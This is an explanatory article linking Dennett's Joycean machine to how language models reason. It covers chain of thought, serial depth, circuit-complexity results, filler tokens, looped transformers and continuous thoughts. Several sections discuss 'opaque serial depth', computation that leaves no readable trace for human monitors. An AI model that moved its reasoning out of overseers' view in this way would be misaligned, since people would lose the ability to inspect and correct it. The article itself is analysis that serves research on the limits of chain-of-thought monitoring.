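# Serial computation without words in AI: filler tokens, looped transformers, continuous thoughts and Dennett's Joycean machine

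## Dennett's Joycean machine and how a language model reasons in text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from everything written so far. It usually does better on a hard problem if it writes out some working before answering. This working normally consists of readable steps, such as sums, sub-questions and corrections. But some models also answer certain questions better after writing a row of dots, which carry no information about the question. In that case, any useful work between the question and the answer happens in the model's internal numbers, and nobody can follow it by reading the output.

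In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that the stream of conscious thought is a kind of software that takes one step after another. People acquire it largely along with language, and it runs on a brain that works quite differently. Dennett named it the Joycean machine, after James Joyce's stream-of-consciousness writing. A language model that reasons by writing sentences and reading them back fits this description closely, but a model can also reason across filler tokens such as dots, which raises the question of which parts of the description depend on words.

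### Dennett's hypothesis in five claims

Dennett developed the hypothesis in chapters 7 to 9 of the book. It starts from a brain without a headquarters. Many specialist circuits work at the same time, and each produces fragments of narrative that Dennett (1993), in *Précis of Consciousness Explained*, calls multiple drafts. Evolution fitted the specialists for jobs such as ducking, recognising faces, throwing and picking berries, and the brain enlists them for new jobs when their talents more or less suit. Most drafts fade after a brief influence on what the person is doing. A few win promotion to further roles, in quick succession, and the Joycean machine is Dennett's explanation of that orderly succession. (The name belongs to 1991. In later essays, as Bayne (2024) notes in *The stories of Daniel Dennett*, Dennett preferred other images, such as "fame in the brain".)

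The hypothesis bundles at least five claims, and a reader could accept some of them and reject the rest.

Dennett's Joycean machine is serial. Searle (1995), in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, contrasts an ordinary digital computer, which runs through a series of steps very fast, with a parallel machine, in which several channels compute at once and interact. Dennett calls the stream of thought "von Neumannesque" after the mathematician John von Neumann, to whom the serial design goes back. On this account, drafts are promoted one after another. The précis adds that this seriality arises because one coalition of specialists after another becomes dominant. It is not a "hard-wired" feature of the brain, and no component has the job of making the coalitions take turns.

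The Joycean machine is a virtual machine, which is an organised pattern of activity in another machine, with states and operations of its own. For example, a program can let a laptop play games written for an old console. The laptop contains none of the console's chips, but the program keeps track of what the console's memory would hold and carries out the console's instructions one by one. Someone who wants to know why a game froze will examine the simulated memory and instructions, not the laptop's transistors. *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (Dennett, 2018) gives another example from TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program. TeX puts every word in a virtual box, with virtual glue between the boxes, then stretches the line until it meets both margins. The glue has only the properties Knuth needed, so it is elastic and sticky but has no smell.

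Searle points out that a serial computer can carry out any computation that a parallel network can. Dennett proposes the reverse, a serial machine running on parallel hardware. How a brain would do this is an open question, as Dennett acknowledged. The 2018 article contrasts a computer's memory elements, which are identical and work in lockstep, with neurons, which are semi-autonomous, unsynchronised and all different. It finds no obvious neural counterpart to Knuth's layers of software and calls the idea "a very promising hunch".

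Language supplies most of the machine's material, though exactly how much, and in what sense, is unclear. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The cognitive functions of language*, takes Dennett to mean a top-level processor that runs on a stream of natural-language sentences, using patterns of reasoning that people absorb as they learn to speak. On that reading, which Carruthers goes on to reject as too strong, the machine consists of language whenever it runs. Dennett's own précis is looser. It concerns memes (Richard Dawkins's term for ideas and habits that spread from person to person by imitation), which it describes as "mostly borne by language" but also by wordless images and other data structures.

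Carruthers distinguishes between language being necessary to develop an ability and language being used each time someone exercises it. One can therefore hold that nobody acquires a Joycean machine without learning a language, and still deny that the machine needs words whenever it runs. Dennett may have leaned this way. In an endnote to a lecture (Dennett 1992, in *Verbal Language as a Communicative System*), he suggested that people need to have learned a language to turn their own know-how into an object of thought, but need not be using it at the time. He added that he had not shown this.

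People seem to vary a great deal in how much of their stream of consciousness is in words. Carruthers reports studies in which the psychologist Russell Hurlburt had people wear headphones that bleeped at random through the day and note what was in their minds at each bleep. Every subject without schizophrenia reported inner speech, at between 7% and 80% of bleeps, and most reported it at more than half. The samples were small, and Carruthers allows that people may report words because they assume that thought comes in words.

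People acquire the machine through learning and culture, though according to the précis, some of what keeps the specialists in order is innate and shared with other animals. Learning and culture add "microhabits of thought", which can outweigh the innate design. People discover some of these habits by chance while exploring what their own minds can do, and adopt others ready-made from the people around them. This claim is separate from the one about language, since a child might learn a step-by-step routine without words, by watching and copying.

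The machine works by self-stimulation, in which a person produces something, perceives it, and the perception sets off the next thing. Dennett drew a wire running from the mouth to the ears, which Real Sciences' *Evolution of consciousness* describes as a virtual wire between two subsystems of one brain. If one circuit holds information that another needs, and no nerve pathway joins them, asking the question aloud can connect them. The question can also be silent. In an example from Dennett's 2018 article, someone asks themselves what they had for breakfast, and a memory of it comes up, along with details they didn't ask for.

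In his 1992 lecture, Dennett told a story about how the habit begins. A mother says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" to a child who does not yet know what the words mean. The child repeats them like a mantra, both near the stove and at other times, and gets into the habit of talking while it acts, at first with a good deal of nonsense. Even so, the words are useful labels. They are distinctive and easy to remember, and they help the child later recall what happened. In time the child can drop the sound and the mouth movements and keep only the web of associations as a private, unvoiced label. Dennett called part of this sketch "laughably crude", but it implies that a label can be useful before its user understands it, and that the routine can continue without the spoken word.

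Developmental psychology offers some support. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* describes Lev Vygotsky's view that children first talk to themselves aloud, then mutter, and finally fall silent while the talk continues inwardly. The talk helps with tasks, as when a rhyme about rabbit ears helps a child keep the steps of tying a shoelace in order. Jean Piaget observed the same chatter but took it for immature conversation that children outgrow, so the observation alone does not show that Vygotsky was right.

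### How a transformer produces a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model, and each layer adds another vector to it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

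Each layer has two parts. In the first, attention, a position takes in information from the positions before it. The layer computes three further vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it multiplies the query *q*ᵢ with the key *k*ⱼ of every position *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*), with *m* running from the first position to *i*

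Here *d* is the length of the key vectors. The layer then forms the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, and adds a transformed version of it to the hidden state at *i*. This allows the hidden state at a pronoun to include information about the name it stands for, many words back. A layer performs many such operations in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The second part of the layer is a small network that processes each position separately.

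Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its keys and values do not change as the text grows. The program can therefore store them for later positions to use. But each layer receives from earlier positions only the keys and values that the same layer computed there. Information can move forward through the text and up through the layers, but never down, so attention cannot carry a useful intermediate result from an upper layer at one position to the lower layers at the next.

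Information from the top layer can return to the bottom by one route. At the last position of the text, the model turns the top hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and appends it to the text. The new token enters at the bottom layer and the next forward pass begins. The token carries far less information than the hidden state, which consists of thousands of numbers, because a choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits.

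### Chain of thought as a loop

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and uses as input for what it writes next. To compute 17 × 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two. Once "340" is in the text, it enters the first layer like any other token, so the model can use all its layers for the addition. Writing out intermediate results therefore increases serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the previous one.

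The text so far determines everything that the loop carries from one step to the next, including the stored keys and values. An engineer could delete the keys and values, run the model over the text again and get the same ones back. The text is still a poor guide to the computation, because the keys and values at a written word can hold far more than a human reader learns from the word. Later positions use them directly, so even an ordinary chain of thought passes information forward without words as well as through the text.

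A language model resembles the Joycean machine in several ways. Its hardware is parallel, with thousands of units in a layer computing at once. The model scores all the candidate words together and one is selected, much as one draft is promoted over its rivals in Dennett's account. The selected word comes back as input, so Dennett's wire from mouth to ear exists here as a few lines of program code. The model works in natural language, and its habits come from culture, since training consists largely of predicting text that people have written. Buckner describes pure language models as models of the linguistic behaviour of an entire society.

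Chatbots also perform like people in some ways. Antikythera's *Generality* compares a chatbot's immediate answers to fast, automatic human thinking and its chains of thought to the slow, deliberate kind. It reports that chatbots without a chain of thought tend to take the same heuristic shortcuts as people. This suggests that the two may reason similarly, though two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

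Dennett's account fits language models worst in its claim that the machine is virtual. He held that nothing in the brain's wiring makes the stream of thought serial, but engineers wrote a language model's one-token-at-a-time loop into its program. The model learns in training to use that loop to split a problem up, write down a partial result and build on it. A model can emit word after word without doing this, as when it recites a memorised poem. If anything here is a virtual machine, the better candidate is a learned routine that runs through the loop, such as long multiplication, because the loop itself is closer to hardware.

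Buckner doubts that a pure language model is a thinker at all and proposes instead to use it as the inner speech of a larger system with separate modules for perception, memory and imagination. Dennett's specialists would then sit outside the language model, and its sentences would coordinate them. In the comparison with a chain of thought, by contrast, the specialists are inside the network and the sentences coordinate the network with itself.

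### Looking inside

A written chain of thought doesn't settle what the model computed, and a row of dots gives a reader no information about it. Researchers therefore examine hidden states directly, and two methods matter most here. One is the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from a middle layer into scores for words, as if it came from the top layer. If "Paris" scores highest at a middle layer, the hidden state already points towards that word, whether or not the model later writes it.

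In an intervention, the researcher removes a hidden state, alters it, or replaces it with one from a run on a different problem, then lets the computation continue. If the answer changes to match the replacement, it depended on the information in that state. If nothing changes, either the model didn't use the state or the same information was also stored elsewhere.

Dennett would have had a reason to prefer the intervention. His 2018 article takes from computer science the rule that one should never postulate a representation without also postulating a user and being able to spell out how that user has access to it. The logit lens finds something that a researcher can read as a word, but an intervention is needed to find out whether the rest of the model uses it.

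A model can do without written reasoning in several ways. It can compute across filler tokens, such as dots. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. A model can also feed a hidden vector, called a continuous thought, back as its next input in place of a word. Not all of these methods add sequential steps. A written chain of thought always combines sequential steps with words, so it cannot show which of the two the Joycean machine needs. Separating them raises the questions of whether a serial virtual machine must be linguistic and how much of Dennett's description fits a system that no longer reasons in words.

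## What makes a computation serial

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. It differs from the total amount of computation. Suppose a group has to add up eight numbers. One person could keep a running total, which takes seven additions, one after another. Alternatively, four people could each add a pair of numbers at the same time, two people could each add two of those sums, and one person could add the last two. This also takes seven additions, but the longest chain is three additions instead of seven.

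The depth of a procedure is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, and the depth of a problem is the depth of the shallowest procedure that solves it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) applies the second definition to neural networks, measuring a network by the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The paper limits the circuit's size because otherwise a huge table of inputs and outputs could replace any amount of step-by-step reasoning.

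Elapsed time also depends on the hardware. A computation takes time proportional to its depth if every operation has its own processor, and proportional to its total work if a single processor does everything. A faster chip reduces the time but doesn't change the depth or the work.

Output that appears one item at a time need not come from a serial computation either. A printer prints a finished list line by line, although no line depends on the one above. Dennett held that drafts are promoted one after another, but the later thoughts might not depend on the earlier ones. His claim about self-stimulation, by contrast, implies serial depth, because each thought helps to produce the next.

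### Pairs and permutations

Some problems split into parts that can be done in any order. One example is finding out whether any two numbers in a list of 100 add up to a multiple of ten. The list contains 4,950 pairs, and checking one pair never depends on the result of checking another. Enough workers could therefore check all the pairs at once, which leaves only the step of seeing whether any check succeeded.

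A chain of thought can have this structure too. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses two kinds of chain for a similar puzzle about triples of numbers. In one kind, each step follows directly from the question, while in the other, called instance-adaptive, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Both kinds are written one token at a time, but only the instance-adaptive steps have to be worked out in order.

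Composing permutations seems harder to split up. In one example, there are five labelled cups in a row and a list of instructions for rearranging them, such as "swap the first two cups" or "move the last cup to the front". The task is to name which of the 120 possible orders the cups end up in. The order of the instructions matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping and then moving gives EBACD, while moving and then swapping gives AEBCD.

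Following 64 instructions one by one takes a chain of 64 steps, but workers can shorten the chain by combining instructions in parallel. Two neighbouring instructions always combine into a single rearrangement, which can be worked out without knowing where the cups are. So 32 workers can combine the instructions in pairs, 16 can combine the results, and after six rounds one rearrangement remains. The depth grows only as the logarithm of the list's length. Nobody knows how to finish in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list, without an enormous number of workers.

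In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) trained transformers on a task of this kind with 64 elements. With four loops, a looped transformer scored 0.8%, about the same as guessing among 120 orders. With six, it scored 100%. Models with a chain of thought scored 0.8% with 16 written steps and 100% with 32. These results show that the task is not 64 steps deep. The pairing method also takes six rounds, but that doesn't show that the model used it.

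### Counting the longest chain

Counting each layer as one operation makes it easier to compare the ways a model can reason. By this count, a model with *L* layers that answers immediately has a serial depth of *L*.

Filler tokens don't change this number. During a forward pass, every operation moves information up one layer and never down, so no chain can have more than *L* links, however many positions the text has.

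Suppose that a model has 60 layers, and that at the first of 100 dots, layer 40 produces a useful intermediate result. Later dots can use that result only from layer 41 onward, so only 20 layers remain to build on it, however many dots follow. The dots allow more work at each layer, and the program can process them all at the same time because they are fixed in advance.

Feeding a result back into the model removes this limit. Each written token goes back in at the bottom layer, so the chain can continue for another *L* layers. Writing *T* tokens and then the answer takes *T* + 1 forward passes. Continuous thoughts work the same way. In a looped transformer, a block of *k* layers that runs *R* times has a depth of *kR*, and each ordinary layer before or after the block adds one.

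| Method | Longest chain | With *L* = 60 and 100 extra positions | Longest stretch without a written token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | *L* | 60 (no extra positions) | 60 |
| *T* filler tokens | *L* | 60 | 60 |
| *T* written tokens | (*T* + 1)*L* | 6,060 | 60 |
| *K* continuous thoughts | (*K* + 1)*L* | 6,060 | 6,060 |
| Block of *k* layers, looped *R* times | *kR* | 120, if all 60 layers run twice | 120 |

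These figures are upper limits set by the model's architecture. A model that writes 100 words of small talk before its answer has a chain of 6,060 layers available but may use hardly any of it.

The last column shows what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that passes through no point a person could interpret. Written tokens and continuous thoughts both add steps in sequence. They differ only in opaque serial depth, because a written chain has to pass through a word every 60 layers, while continuous thoughts can follow one another without producing any words.

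The result can depend heavily on what counts as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a token as interpretable if the model first learned its meaning from ordinary human material and the developers have not since repurposed it. By this rule, a chain of thought that has become garbled in training still counts. A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated passes. For one such model, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper limit of 608,016 steps if the information carried from one pass to the next is uninterpretable, and 23,571 if it is interpretable.

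Those numbers are so large because they count elementary operations on two numbers instead of whole layers. A layer has to add up thousands of numbers, and even in pairs that takes a dozen rounds or so. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where *d* is the length of a hidden state, *S* is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets round up. With 60 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. At this finer grain, filler tokens do add a little depth, since attention has more positions to add up, but doubling the whole text adds only one step per layer.

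Developers have mostly added serial steps by having models write more. Among open-weight models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000 elementary steps. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Circuits and the class TC0

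Counting layers gives a model's available depth. To find out which problems need that depth, theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops, each of which computes one bit from other bits. Theorists measure its size by counting the gates, and its depth by counting the steps on the longest route that a signal can take through it. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every input length *n*, and ask how size and depth grow with *n*.

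TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve when its depth stays constant as *n* grows and its size is at most polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate can take any number of inputs, so counting is easy. The question about pairs of numbers is in TC0 because all the checks can happen in parallel.

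AC0 is TC0 without the MAJORITY gate. TC1 allows the depth to grow in proportion to log *n*, TC2 in proportion to the square of log *n*, and so on. NC1 also allows logarithmic depth, but only gates with at most two inputs, and it lies between TC0 and TC1. The cups problem is among the hardest problems in NC1, so if TC0 contained it, TC0 would equal NC1. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

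According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0. The usual assumptions are that the number of layers is fixed and that the model stores each number with at most about log *n* bits.

### What written tokens, filler and loops add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much a transformer gains from writing a chain of thought depends on how the chain's length grows with the input. If the length grows in proportion to the input length *n*, a transformer can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading of the input. This includes the cups, for which 120 states are enough. If it grows polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. In the proof, each written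 token records one step of a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, and later forward passes use those records to reconstruct the machine's tape.

The proofs that a chain suffices use a slightly idealised transformer. It divides its attention equally among only the best-matching positions, and its layers can normalise a selected part of the hidden state. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result under different assumptions. With *T* written tokens, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can, even if it stores each number with a constant number of bits.

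A polynomial number of filler tokens cannot take a model outside TC0. Pfau and colleagues explain that the extra positions make the equivalent circuit larger, but its size remains polynomial and its depth constant. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved the converse in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showing that fixed-depth transformers with enough filler can solve every problem in TC0.

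Their construction assigns each filler token one combination of input positions to check. For a question about triples of *n* items, it uses *n*³ filler tokens, one per triple, so 100 items require a million tokens. Attention then counts how many checks succeeded. A question with more nested conditions needs more layers, but the number of layers does not depend on *n*.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, imitated a circuit more directly. Their filler tokens stand for the circuit's gates and wires, and two layers of the transformer carry out one layer of the circuit. They also proved that, for any given number of layers, some problems cannot be solved with any polynomial amount of filler but can be solved with more layers. These results seem fairly robust. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded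 Transformer Expressivity*, found that numerical precision and depth change what padded transformers can compute, but the type of attention and the length of the hidden states do not, provided each position has enough bits to tell it apart from the others.

Looping adds the missing depth. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a padded transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC1 if the number of times it repeats a block of layers grows in proportion to log *n*, and exactly those in TC2 if that number grows with the square of log *n*. Logarithmic looping is therefore enough to solve the cups problem, as the pairing method would suggest.

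Xu and Sato compared written chains of thought with latent thought, their term for both continuous thoughts and loops. They proved that a chain of thought can carry out a computation in steps proportional to the computation's size, whereas latent thought needs steps proportional only to its depth. To add the eight numbers in the example, a model that reasons in text would write seven sums, while one that reasons in vectors could finish in three rounds because a vector can hold several sums at once. The proof assumes that the vectors and the network can grow as large as the problem requires, and that a different model can be used for each input length.

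In the table, equal numbers of written tokens and continuous thoughts give the same depth, but a short chain of tokens can be replaced by parallel computation because each token carries so little information. Li and colleagues showed that a chain whose length grows only as log *n* does not get a transformer past the limits for one without a chain. With a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains of that length is polynomial in *n*, so a parallel machine can test all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. The model performs those steps in sequence, but the problem doesn't require it to. This method fails for continuous thoughts because there are far too many possible vectors to test.

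Written chain of thought has an advantage over latent thought on some problems. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) reports that *T* loops can simulate *T* steps of a deterministic chain of thought. But a model that writes its steps also samples its tokens at random, so it can run randomised algorithms. Xu and Sato showed that this helps with estimating how many solutions a problem has. Latent thought, as they define it, makes no random choices until it produces an output token.

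### Which separations are conjectures

Theorists have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0. No AC0 family can compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The cups problem is also outside AC0, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers and constant precision cannot solve it for lists of every length without a chain of thought or some other source of depth. London and Kanade also proved that filler adds power at constant precision, at least if engineers can build a separate model for each input length.

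At the higher, logarithmic precision, the limits mostly rest on conjectures. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or even that it is smaller than P. If TC0 equalled NC1, a fixed number of layers with enough filler could solve the cup problem for a list of any length. If TC0 equalled P, filler could in principle do everything that a polynomial chain of thought can. Hardly any theorist expects either equality to hold. Nobody has proved that filler adds any power at all at this precision, either.

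The advantage of latent thought with few steps over written thought depends on the assumption that TC1 is larger than TC0, TC2 is larger than TC1, and so on, while the advantage of written thought depends on the assumption that randomised algorithms can approximate some counts that deterministic ones cannot. Both still appear to be open questions, since the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning version of Xu and Sato's paper states them as assumptions.

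### From growing inputs to a finite model

All these theorems concern what happens as *n* grows while the number of layers stays fixed. A real model has a maximum input length, and a large enough table could hold the right answer to every input up to that length. Being in TC0 therefore doesn't prevent a model from solving a given problem at a given size. The pairing method composes 64 permutations in six rounds, so a 60-layer model might well have enough depth to do it in one forward pass.

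*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured where the limit falls for small transformers. The models had to compose lists of permutations from a set of 60 called A5, so guessing gives an accuracy of 1.7%. Without a chain of thought, models with two layers kept track of about the first 8 permutations in a list, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. One composition per layer would have given only two, four and eight, so the models must have combined many permutations in parallel.

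The same researchers trained four-layer models to write down the running result after every element, and the models were right every time on lists of up to 128 elements. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. He and colleagues attribute this to a theorem that no circuit of fixed depth can do better than guessing once the list is long enough. For TC0, such a theorem would imply that TC0 and NC1 differ, which is still a conjecture, so the theorem is at least as uncertain.

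Limited depth could plausibly explain the failure on 128 elements but not the failure on 8, because a four-layer model that has learned to work without a chain can track about 30. Models that have learned to rely on their chain will fail without it whether or not the task is too deep for them.

Training also makes it harder to tell how long a chain has to be. He and colleagues found that models did no better than guessing if their chain skipped any of the running results. Yet Xu and Sato's models composed 64 elements in 32 written steps. Xu and Sato tried two ways of training with shortened chains and reported the better one, so the failure in the other experiment probably reflects how the models learned, not how many steps the task needs. London and Kanade had a similar problem with parity. Filler helped their two-layer models, but no model learned the task from the final answer alone, so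 the researchers had to supply the correct intermediate values during training.

Larger models can do worse than the small ones. He and colleagues gave open-weight Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the A5 task in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With a full chain of thought, the largest model was right 62% of the time on four rotations and 29% on eight. With filler or no chain of thought, no model scored above 3%, even on four rotations. A lack of depth is unlikely to be the reason, since two layers are enough for eight elements in a network trained only on this task. The Qwen3 models had presumably never learned to do the task in a single pass.

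## Filler tokens: more room to compute but no more steps in sequence

Filler did not help the Qwen3 models compose permutations, but several other large models answer some kinds of question more accurately with it. The filler is normally the same for every question, such as 100 dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. In most experiments, the researchers insert the filler after the question, and the model writes only the answer.

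A pause token is a filler token that developers add to a model's vocabulary. It has its own vector, which is trained along with the rest of the model, so the model can learn a use for it. A dot, by contrast, already has other uses in ordinary text, and a model that benefits from a row of dots may not have been trained to do so.

Repeating the question also makes the input longer without adding information. Pfau and colleagues count a repeated question as filler, but it contains the problem, which dots don't. The model processes the first words of a question without access to the last ones, but at every word of a second copy, it can use the whole question. A gain from repetition, unlike a gain from dots, could therefore come from a better reading of the question.

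### Early results with dots and pause tokens

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether a chain of thought helps because of its content or only because it gives the model more room to compute. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They replaced the model's written reasoning with tokens of three dots each, up to the length of the longest chain it had written for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any set and fell slightly on some.

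Filler had little chance to help on most of these questions, since even real reasoning raised accuracy by more than five percentage points on only one set. On that set, of algebra word problems, real reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, but filler had no effect.

Sachin Goyal and colleagues had more success with pause tokens. As London and Kanade describe it, Goyal's team pretrained a transformer to take up to 50 pause tokens before responding, and it then did better on benchmarks of common-sense questions and school mathematics. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports mixed results when training included pause tokens only at fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage. This suggested that models had to learn to use filler early and over a long period of training, if they could use it at all.

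### Finding triples over a row of dots

Pfau and colleagues showed that a small transformer, with 34 million parameters and four layers, can learn to use dots as filler tokens. Its task, 3SUM, was to tell whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short row of digits. The digits in each place are added separately, and only the last digit of each sum counts.

Take the list A = 01, B = 10, C = 73, D = 27. The answer is yes, because of B, C and D. Their first digits add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and their second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, and both sums end in zero. One way to find this out is to add up every pair and look for a third item that would complete it:

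| Pair | Sum | Item needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 11 | 99 | no |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | no |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | no |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | yes, D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | yes, B |

No row of the table depends on another, so six dots can do the work at the same time. In one layer, each dot attends to its two items and adds them. In the next layer, it searches the list for the item it needs. The answer position then checks whether any dot has found its item. A longer list requires more dots but no more layers.

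With lists of 12 three-digit items, the models with dots were right every time. Models without dots scored 66%, which is close to guessing on this data, even after five times as many passes through the training examples. With only six items, both kinds of model learned the task.

The models that learned this method were also trained on examples with a written chain of thought in place of the dots. The chain listed the sums of the pairs, much like the table, so it provided examples of what to compute at each position. Models trained only on questions, dots and answers reached about 71% accuracy on lists of 14 items, the same as without dots.

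Training on instance-adaptive chains did not teach models to use dots. These chains check the second digits of a triple only if its first digits add up to zero, so later steps depend on results written down in earlier ones, and dots don't record any results. In eight of nine runs, models trained on such chains did no better with dots than without. In the ninth, the model still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly needed them.

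This seemed to limit what filler could do for ordinary language models. Most reasoning that people write down is instance-adaptive, so a model would have to find parallel methods on its own. Some of the clearest gains from filler have since appeared in arithmetic, although Pfau and colleagues expected adding whole numbers to be too simple for large models to benefit.

### Large models that use filler without special training

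By late 2025, some large models could use filler, apparently without any training for it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on 907 mostly easy competition problems, most of them from an American middle-school contest, and on computer-generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each. Each prompt contained ten solved examples followed by the new problem. The filler was a row of numbers, counting to 300 for the competition problems and to 100 for the arithmetic. The model had to reply immediately with a number. For Anthropic's Claude models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for written reasoning.

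The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. In the repetition columns, the prompt contained each competition problem five times and each arithmetic problem ten times.

| Model | Competition: plain | Filler | Repeated | Arithmetic: plain | Filler | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47 | 53 | 54 | 53 | 32 | 68 |
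| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 29 | 31 | 25 | 26 | 33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 33 | 36 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Of the 17 models that Greenblatt tested with filler on the competition problems, nine showed no statistically clear gain, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 235B. Repeating the problem helped more reliably, especially for weaker models. The kind of filler made little difference for Opus 4.5, which scored 50% with dots and 51% with placeholder Latin. On arithmetic, it scored slightly lower when the filler was a count to 1,000 (56%) than when it was a count to 100 (59%).

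On the competition problems, Opus 4.5's gain came from the filler itself, not from being told that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this by varying the wording after a reader raised the question. With filler, the score was 51.1% with the usual explanation, 50.4% with no explanation, and 51.1% with the numbers described as "distractor tokens". With filler promised but not included, the score was 45.8%, almost the same as the 45.2% for a plain prompt.

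We can't tell from these problems how many dependent steps a model took. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, therefore used questions in which one fact leads to another. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to arrive at 86 before it can identify the element as radon. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on questions that link two facts, and from 18% to 34% on questions that link three. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% and from 5% to 7%. On questions that link four facts, every model scored at or near chance.

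Opus 4.5 has enough layers for four easy lookups in a row. It followed chains of four links more than 75% of the time when the prompt contained tables of all the facts and repeated the problem, and repetition, like filler tokens, adds no depth. The models may fail on chains of four facts recalled from training because recalling a fact takes more layers than finding it in a table, or because the errors at each link add up.

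Gemini's figures are less certain than the others. Greenblatt could not switch off its written reasoning, so he counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. Some amounts of filler and repetition made such replies much more frequent. This may explain why Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53% to 32% with filler, although it gained from filler elsewhere. There is also a small chance that Gemini sometimes produced reasoning that Greenblatt's software did not receive, which would make its scores too high.

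### Gains that may have other causes

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found similarly uneven effects across 13 models. Counting to 100 as filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy at multiplying four-digit numbers from 72% to 82%, but GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, showed no clear gain on multiplication or on arithmetic like Greenblatt's.

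Repeating the word "pause" many times after the question raised Opus 4.5's score by 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. Putting the filler before the question changed the scores by less than two points, up in one case and down in the other. This difference is expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, because positions before the question cannot attend to it.

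Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation less well. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt had no solved examples helped it most when there were five or ten. If filler only provided room to compute, its content should not matter so much. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied correctly 91% of the time with ten solved examples and no filler, but almost never with a list of animals as filler, because it then produced long outputs instead of short answers.

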